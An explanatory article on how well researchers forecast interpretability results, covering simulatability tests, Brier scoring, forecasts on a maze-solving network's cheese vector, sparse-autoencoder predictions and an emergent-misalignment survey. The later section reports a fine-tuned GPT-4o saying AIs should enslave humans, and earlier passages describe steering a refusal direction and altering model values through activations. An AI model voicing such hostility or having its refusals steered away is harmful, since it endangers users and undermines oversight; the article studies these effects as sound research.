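# How well can researchers predict the results of interpretability methods?

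## What is predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists of a very large collection of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the network produces the right outputs. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and mostly they do not know what it is. Interpretability researchers try to recover all or part of that procedure by reading or altering the numbers inside the network.

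Interpretability researchers' explanations of neural networks are often detailed and persuasive, and it is hard to tell a correct one from one that only sounds right. An obvious check is to use the explanation to predict what the network will do, or what the next experiment on it will find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, includes prediction in its definition of the field's goal. It defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

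### The parts and the tools

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while it processes an input. When a language model processes the words "the capital of France is", each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. These lists are activations, and the model uses those from the final layer to compute that "Paris" is a likely next word.

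A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers interpret as representing one concept. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in patterns spread across many neurons. One well-known example is a "refusal" direction in chat models, which helps cause them to refuse harmful requests.

To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE might rewrite the activations for the France prompt as a "France" feature plus a "capital cities" feature and a few others. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and guessing what they have in common. Rewriting the activations loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in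 which researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, they might collect the activations for a thousand statements, half of them true, and train a probe to separate the true from the false. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it, because a probe picks up correlations.

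Researchers address that gap with interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. Suppose a researcher reruns the France prompt but overwrites some of the activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the model now answers "Rome", the overwritten activations carried the information about which country was named. The swap doesn't test anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Steering is an intervention that adds or amplifies a direction in the activations to push behaviour one way. For example, a chat model starts to refuse harmless requests when someone adds the refusal direction. Some newer tools use a language model to describe an activation in words or to answer questions about it.

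### Two questions

Researchers can forecast either what a model will do or what an analysis of the model will find. "This chatbot will refuse the request even when it comes as a poem" is a forecast of the first kind. "A probe on the middle layer will separate true statements from false ones" and "deleting these forty features will halve the arithmetic score" are forecasts of the second kind. Forecasts about interventions, such as deleting features, also concern behaviour, but they belong to the second kind because they predict the result of an experiment on an altered network.

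Being able to predict a model's behavior doesn't mean being able to predict what an interpretability method will find. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on the model's activations for general pretraining text, but had one when trained on chat-formatted text. Anybody who had used the chatbot could have predicted the refusals, but would have had no particular reason to predict the missing feature. A researcher may also be confident that a probe for some common concept will work, yet have no idea how the model will act on that concept.

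Tests also differ in what the organisers know. In a prediction challenge, people or AI agents state what will happen before anyone reveals the result, and often before the result exists. In a discovery challenge, the organisers plant an answer and the solvers must find it. For example, the organisers can compile a short program directly into a network's weights, which gives them a true explanation to compare with the solvers' answers. Solvers can usually try something, look at the outcome and try again, while a forecaster gets only one attempt. Success at discovery is therefore good evidence that a tool can recover mechanisms of the planted sort, but much weaker evidence that its user could have predicted how an ordinary network would behave.

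Who does the predicting matters just as much. The predictor can be a human researcher, an AI agent that reads the same material, or a statistical model, such as a regression that uses SAE features to estimate the probability that the next answer will be wrong. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a network's raw weights, which predict its output perfectly if the network itself does the predicting but are useless to a human. A regression that forecasts errors well shows that the activations contain the relevant information, without showing that anybody has understood it.

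### Why the prediction has to come first

Once a result is known, someone can nearly always find an explanation that fits it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A model translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "the" has a gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that activates whenever the model chooses the masculine "el". The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased because it decides gender by profession, or it might represent men, in which case the model is following Spanish grammar. Every sentence in the training data fits both explanations, so more sentences of the same kind won't show which is right.

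A sentence on which the two readings disagree, such as one about a male nurse, does help to decide between them. A researcher who has to write down beforehand whether the neuron will switch on must choose one reading, and the result will contradict one of the two. A researcher who sees the result first can simply pick the reading that fits it. People also tend to believe that they expected a result once they have seen it, and studies have measured this error. Lee and colleagues distinguish this scientific sense of prediction from the usual sense in machine learning, where a "prediction" is whatever the model outputs.

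This problem also occurs in practice. Sharkey and colleagues report that the standard way of labelling a feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it most, also yields plausible labels for arbitrarily chosen directions. In BERT, an older language model, human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from, and each meaning looked fine on its own data. In a position paper, Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods, by judgement rather than measurement, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None passes on all three, and SAEs and probes get a "maybe" for prediction.

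Someone with a good general sense of language models will get many questions right without being given an explanation, so a correct forecast does not by itself show that the explanation helped. This is why researchers put so much effort into control groups in the experiments that follow.

### Where the test came from: simulatability

Scoring explanations by prediction is older than most of the tools above. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers were judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed simple experiments with people, including two that test whether a person can run the model in their head, a property later work calls simulatability. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.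 In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the output and an explanation, and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. The task's name has mostly referred to this version ever since. In forward simulation as first proposed, the explanation can reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so knowing the true answer didn't help, and required people to answer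 every question.

Chen and colleagues took the test to explanations in free text. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability to the degree that such expectations come true. They gave the idea two measures. Write *C\** for the set of new questions to which the explanation implies an answer, by ordinary logic and common sense. Precision is the share of *C\** on which the model gives the answer that the reader inferred:

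precision = (number of questions in *C\** where inferred answer = model's answer) / (number of questions in *C\**)

Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C\**, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to a wider variety of questions. A question about penguins would count towards both measures, but one about chopsticks would count towards neither because the explanation is irrelevant to it.

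They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, and had human annotators infer the models' answers from their explanations. Precision was between 77% and 84%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because random guessing would get 50% and the measure leaves out every question on which the explanation didn't help annotators infer an answer. In one example, GPT-4 says that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, but it also says that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer. Across the whole test, how plausible people found an explanation had almost no relation to its precision (a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect relation).

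Human annotators are expensive, so later experiments often use a language model in the reader's place. The evidence that this is safe is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes/no questions, kappa was 0.50 between two humans and 0.49 between GPT-4 and humans, but the annotators only had to decide what a text implies. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked for a direct guess at the model's next yes/no answer, and the language-model judge matched the human guess only about 60% of the time. Explanations also helped their language-model judges far more than they helped people. Averaged over all conditions, the weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. The 28 human volunteers, who saw a subset of the material,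 improved by 2 points. Results for AI predictors therefore may not hold for researchers.

Most of the explanations in these studies did not use a network's activations. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, and the model writes the free-text explanations of its own behavior. One exception is a method that Hase and Bansal tested, which compares activations to find the known case most similar to the input. The same test works for features and probes if a researcher replaces the explanation with an SAE feature's label or a probe's reading and asks for the same forecast.

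### Accuracy, baseline and uplift

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. Alone, it is a poor measure of skill, because it also depends on how easy the questions were. If a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations, a forecaster who always answers "it will behave" is 95% accurate but has no skill.

The baseline is the score reached without the interpretability tool, and the uplift is the score with the tool minus the baseline. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates and collected over 2,100 responses. On tables of personal data, where the model guessed a person's income bracket, people predicted the model's output correctly 71% of the time with no explanation, and LIME added 11 points. In the counterfactual test, the baseline was 63%, and a method that points to a similar known case added almost 10 points. Every other change was too small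 to distinguish from zero. They split the same data two ways and made twenty comparisons, so it would be unsurprising for one result to look significant by chance. Users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

The choice of baseline can change what an uplift means. The second experiment in Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about short texts. Showing the predictor the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had written for an earlier question raised the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama by 24 points. Showing it the sentence that had most influenced the earlier answer added 17 points, and showing it the single most influential word added nothing. When the predictor was given Llama's reasoning but asked about the other models, the uplift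 was still 18 points on average. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from help with the reading task rather than from information specific to Llama. If the baseline is a predictor that sees some other model's reasoning, the uplift shrinks to about 6 points.

### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who says "probably" should do better for being right than one who says "perhaps", and worse for being wrong. The Brier score does this. For *N* forecasts, with *p* the stated probability and *o* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

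Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to each of five events, and three of them happen. Each of the three successes adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the two failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.12 + 1.28 = 1.40, nearly all of it from the two failures, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.28. The forecaster was right more often than wrong but still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

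The problem here is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen, but here 60% did. Five questions are far too few to show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated one who says 80% five times will see three or fewer of the events happen about a quarter of the time. Testing calibration properly requires many questions, and interpretability studies with human forecasters rarely have them.

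Calibration can get worse while accuracy gets slightly better. The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's first experiment rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before each guess. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 answers in 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, clearly a larger effect than the one on accuracy. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

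The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose another forecaster faces the same five questions and gives 99%, 98% and 97% to the three that come true, and 96% and 95% to the two that do not. Every true case ranks above every false one, so the AUROC is 1, even though the probabilities are much too high on average, at 97% for events that happened 60% of the time.

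| Forecasts on five questions, three of which come true | Average stated probability | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 80% | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 50% every time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 60% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99, 98, 97% on the true cases; 96, 95% on the false | 97% | 0.37 | 1.0 |

The forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated on these questions but doesn't separate the ones that resolved yes from the ones that resolved no. The forecaster in the bottom row separates them perfectly but has the worst Brier score in the table.

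Which failing matters more depends on how the predictions will be used. A high AUROC is enough for someone who has time to read a hundred transcripts out of a million and wants the suspicious ones at the top of the pile. Someone who has to say how often a model will misbehave after release needs accurate probabilities, which AUROC doesn't measure. If every number in the bottom row were halved, the AUROC would still be 1.

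## Forecasts made before an interpretability study was published

Outsiders rarely get to predict the results of an interpretability study, but they could in early 2023. A small team led by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had finished the first phase of a study of a maze-solving neural network but had not yet released it. Turner posted a list of questions about the results, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (TurnTrout, 2023), and asked readers to answer them publicly with probabilities. The study came out less than two weeks later.

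The team members had been writing down their own predictions throughout the project so that they would notice when a result surprised them. Researchers mostly publish what works, so readers could take the announcement of a study as a hint that its methods succeeded. Turner promised to release the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as evidence of success.

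### The mouse and the cheese

The network controls a mouse in a simple computer game. Its input is an image of the whole maze, 64 by 64 pixels, and it picks a direction to move with no memory of earlier moves. It has about 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each of its activations from a small patch of the layer before, so information spreads across the image only gradually.

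Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and the training process strengthens whatever led to a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, with the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had no loops, so exactly one direct route led to the cheese. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time.

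A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the top-right corner would both have done well in training. They behave differently only when the cheese is elsewhere. In those mazes, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it. Most of the questions concern mazes with a "decision square", a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top right.

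Turner's team had a stake in the answer because its members favoured shard theory, the idea that training gives a network several drives, each active in certain situations, rather than one overall goal. The questionnaire asked for 34 probabilities, plus 11 more in an appendix. Some were about the mouse's behaviour, but most were about what the team would find inside the network or manage to do by editing it.

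### What readers expected

A handful of people answered, and most of them skipped some questions. They disagreed widely on several of the rest.

| Question | Public answers |
|---|---|
| The network has a single goal that it plans towards | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% |
| The team will conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly for cheese and one for the corner | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% |
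| By altering activations, the team can halve the mouse's cheese-seeking and mostly preserve its trips to the corner | 85%, 90%, 92% |
| A linear probe halfway through the network can read off the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy | 60%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% |
| It is possible to change where the mouse is trying to go without harming its general ability to solve mazes | 12%, 25%, 30%, 60%, 80% |
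| Retraining the network into a pure cheese-seeker is easy, and takes under 10% of the original computing power | 0.001%, 30%, 80%, 85% |

Some of this disagreement was about what counts as a "pure" cheese-seeker. The forecaster who gave 0.001% to the retraining question explained that a sufficiently strange maze could always confuse the mouse, so it could never be a pure cheese-seeker. The forecasters who said 80% and 85% presumably had a lower standard in mind.

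The forecasters' written reasons are often more informative than their numbers. One forecaster, who admitted he had talked with the team about its results, expected the mouse to go up and right in general and to turn towards the cheese only within about five squares of it. He thought straight-line distance to the cheese would matter most, rather than distance along the path. Another expected the mouse to take the cheese less often the further the cheese was from the top-right region. A third expected the network to have learned several methods, with the distance to the cheese determining which one prevailed.

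### What the team found

The team recorded the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 random mazes and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Four distances were useful predictors. On 2,000 new mazes, the regression was right 83.3% of the time. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of those mazes, so the four distances improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points over always predicting that it would.

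The largest factor was how close the cheese was to the top-right square. Cheese also attracted the mouse more when it was closer to the decision square, both along the path and in a straight line. The straight-line effect is odd because the mouse can see every wall, and only the path determines how long the trip takes. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, based on shard theory, so it counts as a successful prediction by the team.

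The fourth factor was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 corner block. The team expected a mouse closer to the corner to be more likely to go for the cheese, because its situation would look more like training. This was true when they tested the factor alone, but with the other factors held fixed, a mouse closer to the corner was less likely to go for the cheese. They said they did not fully understand this.

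The team had also expected to find two goals, cheese and the top-right corner. In several mazes the mouse went to neither, and in one it settled far below the corner block. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions and noticed the mistake only late in the project. They still thought the network had some kind of top-right goal, but concluded that its goals were more complex than those two. Their prediction had made them slower to see the evidence against it, a drawback that advocates of forecasting seldom mention.

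The editing experiments went better than many readers had expected. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference between its activations at a layer halfway through. They called this list of 32,768 numbers the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it from the network's activations throughout a maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese path at the decision square fell from 81% to 3%.

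They then found a way to redirect the mouse. The layer's activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, and on one of these grids the positive numbers appeared where the cheese was. Setting one number on that grid to about 5.5, when the usual value was around 0.6, often sent the mouse towards the matching place in the maze. This worked reliably when the target was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. It is the study's most striking result. Turner had a hunch that it would work, but he was so keen to try it that he didn't write down a prediction first.

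The team also used predictions to choose between explanations. If the cheese vector represented a general motivation to find cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it did almost nothing. One member then suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the image. If so, a vector from one maze should work in a different maze with cheese in the same position, and fail where the cheese was elsewhere. Both predictions were correct. The altered network should also have behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, but it did so only in some mazes.

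Another of these predictions did less well. The team identified eleven grids that seemed to track the cheese, and hypothesised that they affect behaviour only by passing on its position. If so, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. On average over 30 mazes, this replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88%, compared with 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place. Replacing eleven grids that supposedly had nothing to do with cheese changed them by 0.60% and 0.54% respectively. The change was smaller when the cheese was in the same place, as predicted, but it should have been close to zero and was larger than the change from the unrelated grids. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

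### Scoring the forecasts

TurnTrout promised a retrospective post with the team's own answers. The forum lists ten later posts and comments that link to the questions, but none appears to be that retrospective. The published study briefly mentions that the forecasters had expected the network not to have a single goal, but it does not resolve the questions one by one, so readers have to work out any scores from the findings.

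Three of the questions in the table above have reasonably clear outcomes. The team concluded that the network has no single goal, but has some kind of goal for cheese and some kind for the top right. The words "at least two" allow for the others. The cheese vector cut cheese-seeking at the decision square by far more than half and made trips to the top right more likely. Given these outcomes, the Brier score (lower is better) is as follows.

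| Question | Outcome | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | No | 0.00003 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64 | 0.165 |
| At least two sub-policies | Yes | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.09 + 0.0225 | 0.111 |
| Halving cheese-seeking | Yes | 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0064 | 0.013 |
| All twelve answers | | 1.254 in total | 0.104 |

The overall score of 0.104 is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Half of the error comes from one person, who gave the single goal a probability of 80%. This person had recently done interpretability work on a network trained for a related game, so they were probably not the least qualified of the group. Their answer doesn't match the study's remark about what forecasters expected, so they may have posted it after the study came out.

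The good score is weaker evidence that people could predict the results than it seems, because the questionnaire revealed some of the answers. It defined a decision square as a place where the mouse "must choose between going towards the cheese and going to the top-right". Readers who accepted this definition had good reason to believe that both places attract the mouse.

The appendix asked about the distances in the regression. It listed ten of them and asked, for each, whether a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese once the others were held fixed. One person answered publicly. Four of the ten are the factors that ended up in the regression, so their direction is known. He gave 70%, 73% and 90% to three that were true and 40% to the one that surprised the team:

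(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.10² + 0.40²) / 4 = 0.333 / 4 = 0.083

That is a good score, and he was on the right side of 50% even where the team was wrong. But the team dropped the other six distances because they didn't improve the regression's accuracy. If that means they had no independent effect, all six statements were false, and he had given them 92%, 82%, 80%, 40%, 35% and 32%. His score over all ten questions would then be 0.288, worse than always saying 50%. The regression can't really show whether the six had an effect, because the distances are so closely correlated. The distance from the cheese to the corner square, for example, is nearly the same as the distance from the cheese to the corner block, so once the regression includes one, the other adds little.

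### "At most X% of activations"

In one question, readers forecast whether the team could "easily edit the network to navigate to a range of maze destinations" in at least 75% of random mazes by hand-editing at most X% of its activations. They gave a probability for each of four values of X and for "not possible".

| Forecaster | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
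| B | 35% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 62% | 65% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% | no answer |

The forecasters didn't all answer the same question. A and D treated the columns as cumulative, so that the last two add up to 100%. C's last two add up to only 50%, but all five of C's numbers add up to 105%, which suggests that C treated them as separate alternatives. The version of the question that B copied before answering doesn't mention 75% of mazes, so the wording probably changed. A pointed out that the meaning of "X% of the activations" depends on what counts as a single activation.

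The result doesn't settle the question either. The team redirected the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, or about 0.003%, which is well below even the smallest threshold. However, this worked reliably only towards the upper right, and the team did not measure how often it worked across mazes. They published three random mazes without selecting for success, and the mouse could not be steered at all in one of them. It is unclear whether the upper right of a maze counts as "a range of destinations".

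The five forecasters' Brier score is 0.66, which is very poor, if the answer for 0.01% is yes, and 0.06, which is excellent, if it is no. The difference comes entirely from how someone reads "easily", "a range" and "75%".

Even a precisely worded forecast can be scored only if someone takes the measurement. One reader ignored the template and wrote forecasts with his own thresholds. He gave a 75% chance that the team would not find a way to bring the mouse to cheese in the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes by editing under 10% of the activations. Success meant reaching the cheese at least a third of the time, within the number of steps the mouse usually needs for the top-right. This forecast would be easy to score in principle, but the study contains no such test. The questionnaire also had fifteen careful items on how often the mouse's favourite move leads to the square rated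 highest by the network's "value head", an extra output that estimates how much reward lies ahead. One reader gave a 98% chance that this happens at least 25% of the time at decision squares, and another gave 40%, but the team left the analysis for a later release.

### What the maze exercise can support

The forecasters were a few volunteers from a forum where Turner's ideas were well known, and they chose which questions to answer. One of them had discussed the results with the team beforehand. Another put his forecasts in an online document and later posted only a couple of them publicly. Five people's answers to one question are not five independent tests, because they are all scored against the same result.

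The forecasters reasoned from the description of the training and a general sense of how such networks behave. The exercise therefore measures how predictable the results were to informed outsiders, which is the baseline an interpretability method would have to beat. It can't measure how much an interpretability tool improves forecasts, because none of the forecasters had one and there was no control group.

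A commenter also objected that people can blame a wrong forecast on whichever assumption they like least. He suggested conditional forecasts instead, of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it doesn't, I expect that". The team reasoned about the cheese vector this way, and those predictions changed its view of the network more than any of the 34 probabilities could have.

### From the maze to language models

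The cheese vector led Turner to a bolder conjecture, that adding and subtracting activations could change deep properties of a model without retraining it. For example, someone could run a language model on prompts that invite nice answers and on prompts that invite nasty ones, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" to the activations in later runs. This is now a standard form of steering.

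Early in the project, Turner wrote down a 60% probability that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. On 4 March 2023 he lowered it to 35% because a few other vectors had failed on the maze network. Five days later he raised it to 65% after seeing further results and learning about related research. He also estimated a 50% probability that the technique would work on networks that play Atari games, then lowered it to 30% and later raised it to 80%.

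In the following months, Turner and others steered two language models, GPT-2 and then Llama 2, by adding vectors of this kind. In 2024 he wrote that the conjecture seemed true and that he considered it his most successful prediction. If the language-model forecast came true, his Brier score on it is 0.16 for the original 60%, 0.42 for the 35% and 0.12 for the final 65%. By his account, many colleagues were incredulous when he made the original forecast, so it deserves more credit than its score indicates. But Turner himself judged whether it came true, and he had said at the time that how deeply or reliably steering changes a model's values was a separate question.

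### Ten probabilities for a sparse-autoencoder paper

Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long criticised interpretability for not being useful in practice, published probabilities on 5 May 2024 for ten things the AI company Anthropic might do in its next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper appeared later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Casper assessed his predictions in a later post, *Five tiers of rigor for safety-oriented interpretability work* (2024), and their full wording is preserved in a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

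| What the paper would do | Probability | Casper's verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Adapt the model through its SAE, and beat standard cheap retraining | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
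| Use the SAE to strip out abilities that its training data didn't cover | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Use the SAE to flag abnormal inputs | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
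| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Every forecast was on the right side of 50%, and the Brier score is 0.2226 / 10 = 0.022. Casper used a different score. He gave the paper (1 − *p*) points for each thing it did and −*p* points for each thing it didn't do:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74

This score measures how the paper performed, not how well Casper forecast. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected between three and four of the ten events to happen, and three did. He concluded that the paper had underperformed, and he began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did. The shortfall of 0.74 is too small to show that the paper underperformed, because even if his probabilities were exactly right and the ten events were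 independent, the number that happened would typically differ from 3.74 by about one.

The score also depends on how individual items are judged. Anthropic had found features related to harmful behaviour and showed that amplifying or suppressing features changed what the model wrote. A commenter asked Casper whether this wasn't a practical task. He replied that it did not count as competitively fixing a harmful behaviour, because the company had picked examples that suited the method and compared it with no alternative. That seems fair, but a more generous judge could have given Anthropic this one item, which would have changed the score from −0.74 to +0.26.

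Casper's forecasts were good, but they were easy to make. He noted at the time that other researchers had already done the top three things on his list, and that nobody had shown SAEs to be competitive with other techniques in the ways the rest required. Someone who assumed that the next paper would only repeat what earlier papers had done would have got all ten right with complete confidence. The forecasts were also largely about what Anthropic would choose to try. Casper doubted that the company would attempt arbitrary edits, and that they would work if it did. His 5% forecast combines both doubts, so we can't judge the second from the outcome.

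In the later post, Casper made eight new forecasts for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, this time requiring the SAE to compete with suitable alternatives on every item. He gave 60% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, and between 10% and 20% to each of the other seven. A Google DeepMind researcher objected in the comments that "next paper" was a fragile criterion. If his team got good results on any one item, it would probably write a paper about just that, so the number of successes per paper depends on how a team divides up its work. The researcher recommended asking whether each thing would happen by a given date. Casper answered that his probabilities implied 1.65 successes in the next paper, which did not seem crazy to him, but he accepted that the objection had some merit.

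In the prediction market, traders bet on whether at least eight of Casper's original ten items would happen publicly by 26 May 2025, for a model at least roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the seven hard ones within a year. Traders at one point put the probability at 16%, and the market resolved to "no" in June 2025. It was a small market, with 18 traders using play money. Its creator resolved it on the presumption that the items had not happened, and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case.

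Casper was more optimistic about another market, on whether SAEs or a similar method would beat the alternatives on some practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which he called surprisingly low. Some of the later evidence was discouraging. After a two-week project, two researchers, Subhash and Josh, had announced that SAEs were useful for building probes. When they extended the work, they found that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones, and that ordinary probes did equally well even on the case studies that had most excited them. They changed the title of their post, which had originally said that SAE probing was good for "Absolutely something!" Their results concern only one use of SAEs, but they are a direct example of specialists expecting too much from promising early data.

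### A survey with decoy results

The forecasters in both exercises knew which study they were forecasting. A 2025 paper on language models used a better design, although it was about how training affects behaviour, not about an interpretability method.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason.

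Before the paper was published, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experiments and results and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the respondents did not know which were real. They found the real results highly surprising, particularly the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility to humans. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, described this exercise after a number of people said online that they would have expected the findings. *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a commentary on the paper, quotes his reply. Evans later described the exercise to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as "a little survey".

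The decoys address Turner's worry about hints, because respondents can't tell from a result's presence on the list that it happened. But the respondents rated surprise and did not give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. The researchers had found the effect by accident while following up an odd observation from an earlier project, and they wrote a paper about it because it was so unexpected. Researchers will look worse at forecasting in a survey about the most surprising result of the year than in one about typical results.

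Later work makes the respondents' forecasts look a little more reasonable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate the effect in 12 models with publicly available weights, which found it consistently in only two. A researcher who predicted that these models would not consistently show the effect would have been right about most of them.

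The paper also prompted some forecasts of later results. One reader suggested that the effect came from safety training, in which chat models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless, and predicted that it would be stronger in models with more of this training. When the commentator discussed the paper with Claude 3.7, an AI model, it gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, which lacks that training. Two months after publication, Evans (2025) reported in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment* that base models did show the effect, and more strongly than chat models under the same test. The AI's forecast was right and the human's looks wrong, but one question each is far too little to judge which forecasts better.

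Researchers have since begun to use language models to forecast such effects. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a model reads sample rows from a training dataset and an auditor's report, then rates the data on factors that earlier research found to cause broad misalignment, such as whether the data rewards a coherent bad character or only isolated mistakes. These models have a large advantage over the people in the 2025 survey because their instructions describe the phenomenon and its causes.

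### Are researchers well calibrated?

The maze exercise and Casper's list contain 26 human forecasts with reasonably clear outcomes: the twelve in the scoring table, the four about distances whose direction is known, and Casper's ten.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Average probability | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11 | 15% | 0% |
| Above 50% | 15 | 80% | 93% |

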